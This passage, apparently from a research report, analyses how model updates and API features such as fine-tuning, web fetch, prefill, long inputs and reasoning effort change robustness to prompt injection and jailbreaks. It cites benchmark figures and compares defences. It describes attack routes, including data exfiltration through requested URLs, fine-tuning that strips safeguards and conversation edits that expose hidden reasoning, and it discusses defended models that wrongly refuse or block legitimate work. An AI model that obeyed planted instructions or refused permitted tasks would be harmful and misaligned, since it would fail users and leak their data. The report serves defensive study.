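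The substitute model was also more vulnerable in Anthropic's browser tests, which made 10 attempts in each of 110 web environments. Without extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.6 percent), and 21 of those came in the 16 percent of attempts where another model took over. Attacks therefore succeeded in about 12 percent of those attempts and 0.9 percent of the rest. The overall success rate was 6.04 percent for Fable 5, 2.09 percent for Opus 5 and 0.28 percent for Sonnet 5.

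### Whether more capable models resist better

Fable 5.1 and Astra were both more capable than their predecessors and harder to redirect, but more capable models aren't always harder to redirect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates for indirect attacks on three models in the same family: 3.77 percent for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna. The models with higher attack success rates also had higher scores on OpenAI's professional health benchmark, where Sol scored 60.5, Terra 57.7 and Luna 55.7. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that the most capable of the three was the hardest to attack.

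Claude Sonnet 5 is a clearer example. Anthropic describes its Opus and Mythos models as more capable, yet Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rates of the four models in the browser tests and in both coding tests without probes. It did better in coding partly because none of its requests in the older attacker's test went to Opus 4.8, but that can't explain the whole gap, since the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 and Fable 5 directly.

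The models ranked differently when they operated a computer through its screen. With thinking on and no probes, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 (0.07 percent) and 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5 (0.18 percent). Its success rate was 2.25 percent against Sonnet 5 and 2.50 percent against Fable 5. Anthropic does not consider the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 meaningful.

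The type of task mattered for earlier models too. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, but it scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests. So a developer choosing a model for a coding agent should give more weight to coding results than to a general ranking.

A more capable model may be better at detecting that an instruction in an email doesn't fit the user's request, but it is also better at carrying out a complicated instruction when it fails to detect the attack. Training against attacks can outweigh both effects, and OpenAI credits such training for Astra's improvement.

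### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The chance of at least one success reaches about 50 percent at 69 attempts. If an update lowers the chance per attempt to 0.1 percent, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10 percent. Lowering that to 1 percent requires a chance per attempt of about 0.01 percent.

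Real attempts are rarely independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of failing per attempt in each of 100 situations. After 100 attempts in each, an attacker can expect to have succeeded in about 63 of them. Suppose another model always fails in one situation and never fails in the other 99. Its average failure rate on the first attempt is also 1 percent, but further attempts don't help the attacker.

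Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, falls between these extremes. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model worked through a screen with thinking on and no safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6 percent. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been almost certain after 25, so attacks evidently failed every time in some situations. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1 percent.

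The formula works fairly well for the newer models on Gray Swan's benchmark when the number of attempts is small. Opus 5's rate is 0.4 percent for one attempt, from which the formula predicts 3.9 percent for 10 attempts and 5.8 percent for 15. The reported figures are 3.6 and 4.8 percent. A low rate on a single attempt is therefore little reassurance if attackers can keep trying.

Independence matters less to an attacker who sends the same email to many people. If the average chance of success is 1 percent and a thousand assistants read the email, the attack will succeed against 10 of them on average, even if some are more vulnerable than others.

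### Whether anyone can solve the problem completely

In December 2025, OpenAI found a new class of prompt injections against the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. It responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards, but warned that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). According to The Decoder, the company admits that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

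Astra's later success does not contradict that view. Training teaches a model to resist the attacks it has practised on and similar ones, and a test can show how often it fails on the attacks the tester has. Neither can rule out an attack that nobody has thought of. A complete solution would have to guarantee that text from a tool can't act as an instruction, and today's models have no such guarantee.

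Developers can still limit what a deceived model can do. Anthropic's auto mode combines the probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. If each layer independently missed 10 percent of attacks, only 1 percent would get past both. But an attack that gets past one layer may be more likely to get past the other, so the combined miss rate could be higher.

With auto mode on, none of the browser attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic had reported a similar result in July, when no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the 110 scenarios in the September test were a random sample of real situations, zero failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7 percent. These are strong results, but they are for the product as a whole, and a developer who uses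 the same model through the API without these safeguards can't expect the same protection.

Filters on incoming text can also fail against an attacker who keeps trying. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 from 57 to 13 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes.

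### Safer models with more to lose

The risk to users depends on more than the attack success rate:

expected harm = hostile items the model reads × attack success rate × average harm per success

Robustness tests measure only how often attacks succeed, while an update that adds tools can increase the number of attacks and the harm each success does. Suppose an email assistant reads 1,000 hostile messages a year across all its users, and 1 percent of them succeed, for 10 successes. The provider then releases a model that lowers the success rate to 0.1 percent, but also lets it browse the web. If it now encounters 50,000 hostile pages and messages a year, 50 of them will succeed. Each success may also do far more harm if the old assistant could only draft replies and the new one can pay invoices.

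The new model could be the provider's most robust yet and users as a group could still face more risk, because they would use it for new tasks. An individual who uses it only for the same tasks as before may be safer. The update may still be worthwhile if people value the new abilities more than they fear the attacks. Developers can reduce the added risk by giving an agent only the data and permissions that its task requires.

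OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, presenting it as its most robust model to prompt injection. On 29 September it added an appendix to Astra's system card covering dots, an Astra-based product that it describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything".

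## How other API updates affect robustness

Of the other features that providers have added to their APIs, customer fine-tuning has done the most clearly documented damage to robustness, because it can undo a model's safety training. Retrieval and longer inputs give attackers more places to put text. Extra reasoning before a model answers has the best evidence of a benefit, but it helps more reliably against planted instructions than against users who ask for something harmful.

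*Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning, function calling and document retrieval each created new weaknesses in GPT-4. Providers have since added checks to some of these features, restricted others and withdrawn a few, often without giving security as the reason.

### Customer fine-tuning

Fine-tuning through an API lets customers train their own version of a provider's model on examples they supply. This changes the weights, and Qi and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5 that even harmless examples can weaken refusals. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued in a policy brief that letting customers fine-tune a closed model brings its risk much closer to that of an openly downloadable one. According to OpenAI, thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models after it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023.

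Providers responded by testing customers' fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes an assessment of every finished model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. If too many replies fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. Because the threshold is fixed, a tuned model can be less safe than the original and still pass. Microsoft also screens the training data on its Azure service, then simulates conversations with the tuned model before making it available.

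None of the 13 categories in OpenAI's assessment covers harmful tool calls or obeying planted instructions, although customers can fine-tune models to call functions. Chat refusals only partly carry over to tool calls, so a fine-tuned model could pass the assessment and still be unsafe as an agent. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

Training data can also be harmful without looking harmful. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) addresses this with an auditing agent that examines the training data, can query the model from before and after fine-tuning, and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. In tests on eight strong attacks, the agent could detect harmful fine-tuning before deployment. Because it has access to both models, it can look for a regression, which a threshold alone would miss.

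Checks also produce false alarms. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model for planning data analyses had failed the safety assessment. A dataset that had passed earlier now failed too, with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had made a change to prevent this from happening again.

OpenAI is now withdrawing fine-tuning. According to its list of deprecations, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI doesn't mention security in the notice. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, customers discussed other possible reasons, such as newer models' ability to follow instructions and a shortage of computing power.

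The withdrawal will stop anyone from using new fine-tuning jobs to remove safeguards, but legitimate users won't be able to run new jobs either. In another forum thread, a customer who had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters said that prompts and retrieved documents weren't enough to give a character a consistent personality.

### Retrieval and web access

Retrieval adds text from documents or web pages to what the model reads, so attackers can exploit it in the same way as other tool results. Retrieval can also make a model more likely to comply with its own user's harmful requests, as Zhan and colleagues found when they gave Qwen2.5-7B a search tool.

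A model that can open web pages can also leak information. A web address may contain data, and whoever runs the site can see which addresses visitors request. An attacker who redirects an agent could therefore extract private data through an ordinary page request.

Anthropic restricted web access for this reason in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, since 7 October 2026 the service's web-fetch tool has opened only addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session. It can open addresses from a user's message, a search result or a previously fetched page, but not addresses that appear only in Claude's own writing, an attached document or the output of most other tools.

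The restriction makes it harder for a deceived agent to send data out, but Claude can still read a hostile page and be misled by it. The restriction also prevents some ordinary tasks. For example, an agent can no longer open the links in an attached report unless the developer copies them into a user message. Later that month, Anthropic let administrators switch web fetch off for a whole organisation or limit it to chosen sites. Both changes plausibly reduce successful attacks, but Anthropic does not report by how much in these notes.

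### Longer inputs

Providers measure input length in tokens, which are words or word fragments. OpenAI's long-input model of June 2023 accepted about 16,000 tokens, and Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million. Longer inputs leave more room for hostile text, and a model may have to connect distant passages to identify a request's real purpose.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 15 models, using 100 harmful requests. In some tests the input stated the harmful goal, and in others the model had to infer it. A reply counted as unsafe only if a judge model gave it the highest score for fulfilling that goal. The table gives the average share of safe replies, with a range for the three kinds of inference tested.

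| Length of added text | Goal stated outright | Goal had to be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 52–60% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 40–46% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 40–45% |

When the goal was explicit, length alone lowered the average by only five points, mostly because of a few models, especially Gemini 3 Flash, which dropped from 100 to 55 percent. Having to infer the goal lowered the average by at least 40 points even in short inputs, and adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by another 12 to 15. Fu and colleagues found that models could accurately piece together harmless goals of the same kind, so the failures weren't simply a result of missing information.

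Comparisons between versions could also depend on input length. When the goal had to be inferred, Gemini 3 Flash gave more safe replies than Gemini 2.5 Flash in short inputs (18–33% versus 7–9%) but fewer at 64,000 tokens (2–14% versus 12–36%). A tester who used only short inputs would have missed this regression. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 in all nine combinations of length and inference.

These results cover less than a tenth of the input length that Claude Fable 5.2 accepts, so they are a poor guide to how it behaves with longer inputs. Greater reasoning effort made models safer in Fu and colleagues' tests, particularly with longer inputs, but did not eliminate unsafe replies.

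### Token probabilities and enforced formats

Some APIs return the probabilities a model assigns to candidates for the next token. Developers can use these probabilities to estimate how confident the model is. Attackers may be able to use them to learn that a failed attempt came close to working, rather than only that it failed. When OpenAI dropped the feature from GPT-6 Astra, both developers and attackers lost this information.

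Enforced formats limit what the model can write. A developer may want every reply to be a tool call or to follow a fixed layout so that software can read it. But the format may leave no room for a refusal, which may explain Wu, Gao and colleagues' finding on forced tool calls.

Anthropic no longer allows forced tool calls on several models. According to *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Fable 5 accepted them, but Fable 5.1 returns an error. Developers can instead ask for the tool in their instructions and use a strict setting that makes any call match the required layout. This doesn't guarantee that the model will make a call, so it can refuse in words. Anthropic lists the removal of forced calls as a breaking change and doesn't give a security reason for it.

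Newer Claude models also reject prefill, a feature that let the caller write the start of the model's reply. Prefill gave callers a lot of influence over refusals, because a reply's first words strongly affect whether the model refuses. Many callers used it for ordinary formatting. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that Anthropic had removed prefill without a deprecation period and broken existing programs. ProAndMax wrote a package that converts the prefilled text into an instruction. Developers also lost a possible defence, since Hahm and colleagues had made an open model safer by choosing the first words of its replies.

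### Adjustable reasoning effort

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the caller can adjust how much reasoning they do. This setting can change a model's robustness without changing its weights, so a single pinned version can be more robust on one request than on another.

In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more robust to attacks. They did not train the models to resist the attacks. In some tests, text was planted to make a model give a particular wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Longer planted text worked better, but at any given length the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned more. More reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions planted in web pages to zero in most settings.

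The team then combined 60 forbidden questions with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of replies to each question. Robustness rose almost steadily as reasoning increased. In a separate trial, 40 people tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The researchers also tried each successful prompt at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
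|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

An attacker needed, on average, about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. If attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt would have fallen from about 9 to 4 percent. But each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, and the middle three levels hardly differed. The trial is therefore stronger evidence of a difference between the lowest and highest levels than of an improvement at each level.

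Timm and colleagues wrote in their 2026 AI Security Leaderboard that higher reasoning levels "generally make models harder to jailbreak". They suggested that extra reasoning gives a model, or a separate program monitoring its reasoning, more chance to notice an attack. They offered this as a reason for testing models at high settings, so it is an informed judgment rather than a measured result. A developer who uses one of those models at a low setting may therefore get less protection than its leaderboard result suggests.

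### Where extra reasoning stops helping

More reasoning did not stop every attack in OpenAI's study. An automated attacker that could reword harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguous rules, because answering a request might not have broken OpenAI's policy once the attacker had removed its harmful purpose. Some of these successes may therefore have been scoring errors.

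OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a summary of the study, lists two other limits. Some attacks at first worked better as the model reasoned more, because it had to solve the problem before it could give the attacker's altered answer. Attackers could also sometimes make a model skip its reasoning or waste it.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split in 12 open models. They limited reasoning to between 100 and 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored 35 percent of planted instructions at the lowest limit and about 75 percent at the highest. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70 percent of harmful requests whatever the limit. The developer's instructions gave the models a clear rule by explicitly telling them to ignore commands in the data, but whether a request is harmful is often less clear.

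*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) reports less favourable evidence. The study tested four open models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts, with reasoning on and off. The usual outcome stayed the same for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. With reasoning on, three models tended to comply more and GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more, and none improved on both kinds of prompt.

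Ri and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. It predicted whether the model would finally refuse or comply with 76 to 88 percent accuracy, when the two outcomes were weighted equally. The models apparently leaned toward refusing or complying before they wrote any reasoning, and they rarely switched after the first fifth of it.

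On one set of attacks, *RAPO* (2026) found that safety-related text made up 27.9 percent of the reasoning before refusals and 15.7 percent before successful jailbreaks. This result is hard to interpret because reasoning about safety may cause refusals, but a model already likely to refuse may also write more about safety.

Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. Zaremba and colleagues noted that a model can only apply safety rules it knows, and they relied on OpenAI's safety training for that knowledge. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust. That result comes from models that process images as well as text, so it is only suggestive for text-only models. The paper also warns that the benefit fades when attackers can see gradients (calculations of how changes to an input affect the output), which ordinary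 API customers can't see.

The benefit also depends on who chooses the setting. A developer can choose high effort to protect an email assistant from strangers' messages. Someone who misuses the API directly can choose the lowest effort, so a provider needs to test resistance to jailbreaks at that setting. Anthropic no longer lets callers turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1, although it doesn't describe this as a security measure. Callers lose a way to save time and money, but can still lower the effort. The change doesn't guarantee a minimum amount of reasoning, since these models determine when and how much they reason.

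### Visible reasoning and the limits on it

Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models less robust when outsiders could read it. A model may write down a secret or harmful details in its reasoning before deciding to leave them out of its answer. The risk grows with length, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If each token independently has a 0.01 percent chance of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one such token is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000.

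The share of prompt-injection tests in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning did not repeat the planted instruction fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent over that range. The drop overstates the practical danger, since a model may repeat a planted instruction in its reasoning and then correctly ignore it. Visible reasoning is a more direct problem when it contains a secret.

Hiding a model's reasoning prevents outsiders from reading it, but a model that calls tools while it reasons can still act on a bad idea before it reaches its final answer.

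Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning and returns it in "thinking blocks", which developers send back on the next turn so that Claude can continue. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that users could get Claude to reveal this reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation. Some did so for distillation, which is training one model on another's output. Anthropic objects to the copying itself and to the risk that the resulting models will gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards.

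The API now returns an error if a developer changes the earlier conversation and then sends back a later thinking block. This rule applies to every account for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 for Fable 5.1 and three of the 5.5 models.

Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses. Developers used them to shorten long conversations, insert reminders and change the available tools. They can still make these edits if they let the API discard the affected blocks, but Claude then loses the reasoning in those blocks and may use many more tokens. Anthropic has also released beta features for shortening conversations and changing tools without breaking the rule. Anthropic gave these developers an explanation and alternatives, which makes the change easier to defend than an unexplained removal. But the change mainly protects the reasoning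 from copying, and is not evidence that Claude has become better at refusing harmful requests.

Security checks can also slow a service down. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay a streamed reply, which normally appears as the model writes it, while checking a user's possible policy violation, so innocent users who trigger the check wait longer. OpenAI may also block individual end users for suspicious biology or chemistry activity, which is less disruptive than cutting off the developer's whole application.

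### Effects by feature

| Feature | Route | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer fine-tuning | Changes the weights | Can weaken refusals, even with harmless data | Strong for the weakness; limited for how well checks catch it |
| Retrieval and web access | Lets in outside text and can let data out | Weakens robustness unless safeguards compensate | Strong for planted instructions; the effect of Anthropic's fetch limits is unquantified |
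| Longer inputs | Let in more text | Usually weaken robustness, but some models improve | Moderate: 15 models, 100 requests and up to 64,000 tokens |
| Token probabilities | Give callers more information about the output | Probably weaken robustness | Weak: an argument from how attackers could use them |
| Enforced formats | Let callers restrict the reply | Can weaken refusals if the model can't answer in words | Moderate for forced tool calls; weak for strict layouts |
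| More reasoning, hidden from outsiders | Changes how the model works out its reply | Helps against planted instructions; mixed for harmful requests | Strong for planted instructions; conflicting for harmful requests |
| More reasoning, visible to outsiders | Exposes more of what the model writes | Weakens robustness | Moderate: 12 open models, but some exposed text may be harmless |

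## Whether robustness must be paid for in capability

Developers can make tool-using models much harder to redirect with little or no loss of capability. Some defences make a model far less useful, but others stop the same attacks and avoid most of that loss. The trade-off is unavoidable only when an agent must act on a claim it can't check, such as an email saying a manager has approved a refund.

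Whether a model must lose capability to gain robustness matters most for the stated-purpose standard. If better function calling always made a model easier to attack, a provider could fairly ask users to accept the weakness in exchange for the feature. But people use "trade-off" for three different situations.

- An unavoidable conflict is one in which no method could improve robustness without reducing capability.
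- A removable side effect is a loss that more work would prevent. For example, search training made models' queries more harmful until researchers added a penalty to the reward.
- Wider exposure means that a model is no easier to fool but can do more damage when someone fools it, because it can now make payments, for instance.

A provider would not be to blame for an unavoidable conflict between robustness and capability, but a side effect that could be removed suggests that it stopped work too early. If a model is only more exposed to attack, the remedy is tighter permissions, since the model itself has not become weaker.

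### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

The best-known theoretical case for an unavoidable conflict between robustness and accuracy is a proof by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. It concerns classifiers on a simple task, sorting items into two classes. Each item has one strong clue, which points to the correct class 95 percent of the time, and many weak clues, noisy numbers that lean slightly towards the correct class.

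A classifier can be almost perfect if it averages the weak clues. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, each with a mean 0.03 towards the correct class and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it falls on the correct side about 99.9 percent of the time. But an attacker who can shift every weak clue by 0.06 moves the average to the wrong side, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. The strong clue has a value of 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95 percent of the time, with or without an attack.

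No classifier can combine the advantages of both. When the strong clue disagrees with the weak ones, the item may be an ordinary one whose strong clue is wrong, which describes 5 percent of ordinary items. Or it may be an attacked one whose strong clue is right, which describes 95 percent of attacked items. The two look identical, so a classifier must treat them the same way, and each point of accuracy it gains on ordinary items costs 19 points under attack (95 / 5). The theorem is

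accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × (1 − ordinary accuracy)

A classifier that is 99 percent accurate on ordinary inputs can therefore be at most 19 percent accurate under attack, and one that is 96 percent accurate can be at most 76 percent accurate under attack. More training data doesn't help, because the data contain nothing that separates the two cases.

The proof doesn't transfer directly to tool use. Tsipras and colleagues chose a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust against an attacker who can slightly alter every weak clue. Someone who hides an instruction in an email adds text to one message, which the software labels as a tool result, and leaves the user's request intact. A careful human assistant could ignore the instruction and still summarise the inbox, so behaviour that is both useful and robust is possible. Refusals are similar, since harmful and harmless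 requests usually differ in meaning and a model can learn the difference. The theorem's logic applies only if an attacker can make a hostile case look exactly like a legitimate one.

### Claims that an agent can't check

Attackers can sometimes do this. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the approval is real, the agent should act on it. If an attacker invented it, the agent shouldn't. An agent with no way to check sees the same text in both cases, so it must act with the same probability, q, in both:

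chance of obeying the attacker = q

chance of blocking the legitimate request = 1 − q

The two chances always add up to 1, however capable the model is. But the agent can avoid this trade-off by getting more information, for example by asking the user or checking a record of approvals. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that every deployment will contain such indistinguishable cases, but they expect these cases to become more common as agents gain autonomy.

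Some evidence suggests that agents are most vulnerable when users leave them to work out more of the task from the data they read. In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 66.7 percent of banking cases where the user left the action open, and in 13.9 percent where the user specified the task fully.

When an agent can't resolve the doubt, the right choice depends on what each mistake costs. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, calculate that a system should drop a suspicious passage if

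chance that it is malicious > cost of losing a legitimate passage / (cost of losing a legitimate passage + cost of obeying a malicious one)

For a payment agent, obeying a malicious passage might be 99 times as harmful as dropping a legitimate one, so the agent should drop any passage with more than a 1 percent chance of being malicious. If the ratio of harms were reversed for a translation service, it should drop a passage only when that chance is above 99 percent. Two developers could therefore use the same model on the same email and rightly want different behaviour.

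*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a narrower impossibility result for programs that rewrite prompts before they reach the model. If similar prompts get similar rewrites and every safe prompt passes through unchanged, some unsafe outputs must remain. The proof doesn't cover systems that can reject a prompt.

### What defences have cost

Several teams have measured how much defences reduce capability on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. Chen, Peng and colleagues (*SecPO*, 2026) and Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (*RAISED*, 2026) trained models to resist planted instructions. Dhouib and colleagues also tested an earlier training method, SecAlign++. *AutoDojo* includes a test of PIGuard, a filter.

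*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compares designs in which ordinary code limits what the agent can do. In Progent, the model writes a policy stating which tool calls are permitted, and code enforces it. In CaMeL, the model writes a program from the user's request, and the system tracks where every value in the program came from. CapLite fixes the list of actions before the agent reads any outside data, and accepts recipients, amounts and other key details only if the user stated them. The table gives results without and with each defence, using fixed attacks.

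| Defence | Type | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecPO | Training | Qwen3.6-27B | 89.7% → 90.7% | 26.9% → 0.0% |
| RAISED | Training | Gemma-4-12B | 84.5% → 83.5% | 39.5% → 1.0% |
| SecAlign++ | Training | Gemma-4-12B | 84.5% → 77.3% | 39.5% → 1.1% |
| PIGuard | Filter | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 89.5% → 54.4% | under 10% → 0.0% |
| Progent | Limits in code | 15 open models | 59.4% → 43.8% | 16.7% → 4.9% |
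| CaMeL | Limits in code | 15 open models | 59.4% → 24.9% | 16.7% → 0.1% |
| CapLite | Limits in code | 15 open models | 59.4% → 28.1% | 16.7% → 0.0% |

The two newest training methods barely changed the score on this test. SecPO gained one task out of 97 and RAISED lost one, a change of about 1 percentage point each. SecPO also held up fairly well against an attacker who adapted to the model and made up to 800 attempts per case. On a subset of 80 cases, that attacker's success rate fell from 81.3 to 8.8 percent. All of SecPO's AgentDojo results, both before and after training, include a simple extra defence that repeats the user's request.

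PIGuard's protection seems too small to justify the loss in capability. It lowered task completion by 35 points to stop attacks that rarely worked without it, and an adaptive attacker still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time.

The designs that enforce limits in code reduce capability substantially, and they are not equally secure. Progent still let 4.9 percent of attacks through, while only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL and none against CapLite. Part of the capability loss is due to the models used, 13 of which had 12 billion parameters or fewer. One of them failed to produce a working CaMeL program in 68 percent of runs. In 43 percent of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks, the model's plan left out a necessary action. More capable models would probably lose less capability under these designs.

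Another part of the capability loss comes from CapLite's design. If a recipient's address appears only in a tool result, CapLite asks the user to confirm it, and the test counted every such question as a failure. These questions made up 8 to 12 percent of CapLite's failures, and a real user could have answered them.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a separate test in which Progent also reduced task completion under attack, from 47.5 to 20.8 percent in messaging and from 56.3 to 28.5 percent in office software. The defence needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

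AgentDojo may understate how much crude defences reduce capability, because its tasks seldom require an agent to follow legitimate instructions in a tool result. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduces a benchmark that does require this, and finds that GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks on it with defences that had done reasonably well on AgentDojo. On the new benchmark, SecAlign++ cut Gemma's completion rate from 61.7 to 45.6 percent, while RAISED cut it only to 60.0 percent. SecPO left Qwen's rate unchanged at 71.7 percent.

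### Training that keeps a model useful

Dhouib and colleagues explain where SecAlign++ and similar methods go wrong. In one example, a user authorises a password change, and one of the agent's tools returns the verification code. The original model reads the code and changes the password, but the defended model stops and asks the user for the code. Its training penalised following instructions planted in tool results and gave it little practice at following legitimate ones, so it became less likely to follow either.

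RAISED and SecPO avoid this by using the original model's behaviour as the target:

defended model's response to the input with an attack = original model's response to the same input without it

The trainers can calculate this target because they planted the attack and know what the input looked like without it. RAISED also trains on clean inputs and on tasks that can't be finished without following a tool's legitimate directions. The method works only if there is a correct response once the planted text is removed, so it can't settle the refund email, where the right response depends on a fact outside the text.

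Some defences make models leave out text they should process, a loss that attack success rates don't measure. Hermon and colleagues gave models jobs such as translating a document that contained a planted question, which the model should translate without answering. The SecAlign method cut the share of planted questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered from 49.1 to 0.7 percent, but raised the share it ignored from 7.7 to 26.1 percent. The team then trained the model further to prefer keeping such text. On editing tasks, which this training had not included, the share it ignored fell from 53.5 to 16.8 percent and the share it answered stayed below 1 percent, so most of the loss was a side effect that training could remove.

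When OpenAI trained a commercial model, GPT-5-Mini, to give tool results and users less authority than the developer, the model became more robust but did slightly worse on some other measures. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) report in *IH-Challenge* that its score for resisting planted instructions rose from 0.44 to 1.00 on an internal test. Its science score stayed at 0.83, but its win rate in chat against an older model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

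### Refusing harmless requests

The most familiar drawback of safety training is wrongful refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request. For example, in the small trial of written refusals described earlier, some models stopped making harmless tool calls. A low attack success rate can also come from a general failure to follow instructions, as may have happened with GPT-3.5 v1106.

Developers can reduce wrongful refusals by changing the training data. Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. Including these requests raised the model's average score for avoiding wrongful refusals from 0.831 to 0.950 and its helpfulness in sensitive conversations from 0.613 to 0.773, but slightly lowered its robustness, from 0.957 to 0.941.

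The wording of refusals in safety-training data matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates each refusal into the statement of refusal and the reason for it, and finds that the statement drives wrongful refusals. Models trained only on the reasons wrongly refused less often and were rarely less safe.

### Agents that check before acting

MOSAIC, a training method that Microsoft researchers first posted in March 2026, treats refusal as one of the actions an agent can choose. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent writes a plan, optionally writes a safety check, and then calls a tool, answers or refuses. In training, the agent attempts each task four times. A judge model compares every pair of attempts, and each attempt earns 1 point per win and half a point per tie. The reward also favours correct formatting and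 penalises long turns.

The team trained four open models. GPT-4o and GPT-5 received only the instructions and a tool for refusing, with no training.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Planted instructions followed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 40% → 33% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 43% | 44% → 85% |
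| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 28% → 39% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 30% → 18% | 84% → 79% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0% → 92% | 0% → 19% | 67% → 27% | 89% → 93% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 0% → 91% | 0% → 24% | 3% → 2% | 98% → 99% |

Phi-4 most clearly traded safety for usefulness. It initially refused 43 percent of harmless tasks, and as it refused fewer, it also followed more planted instructions. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, resisted planted instructions slightly better while completing almost twice as many ordinary tasks, though it also refused more harmless tasks.

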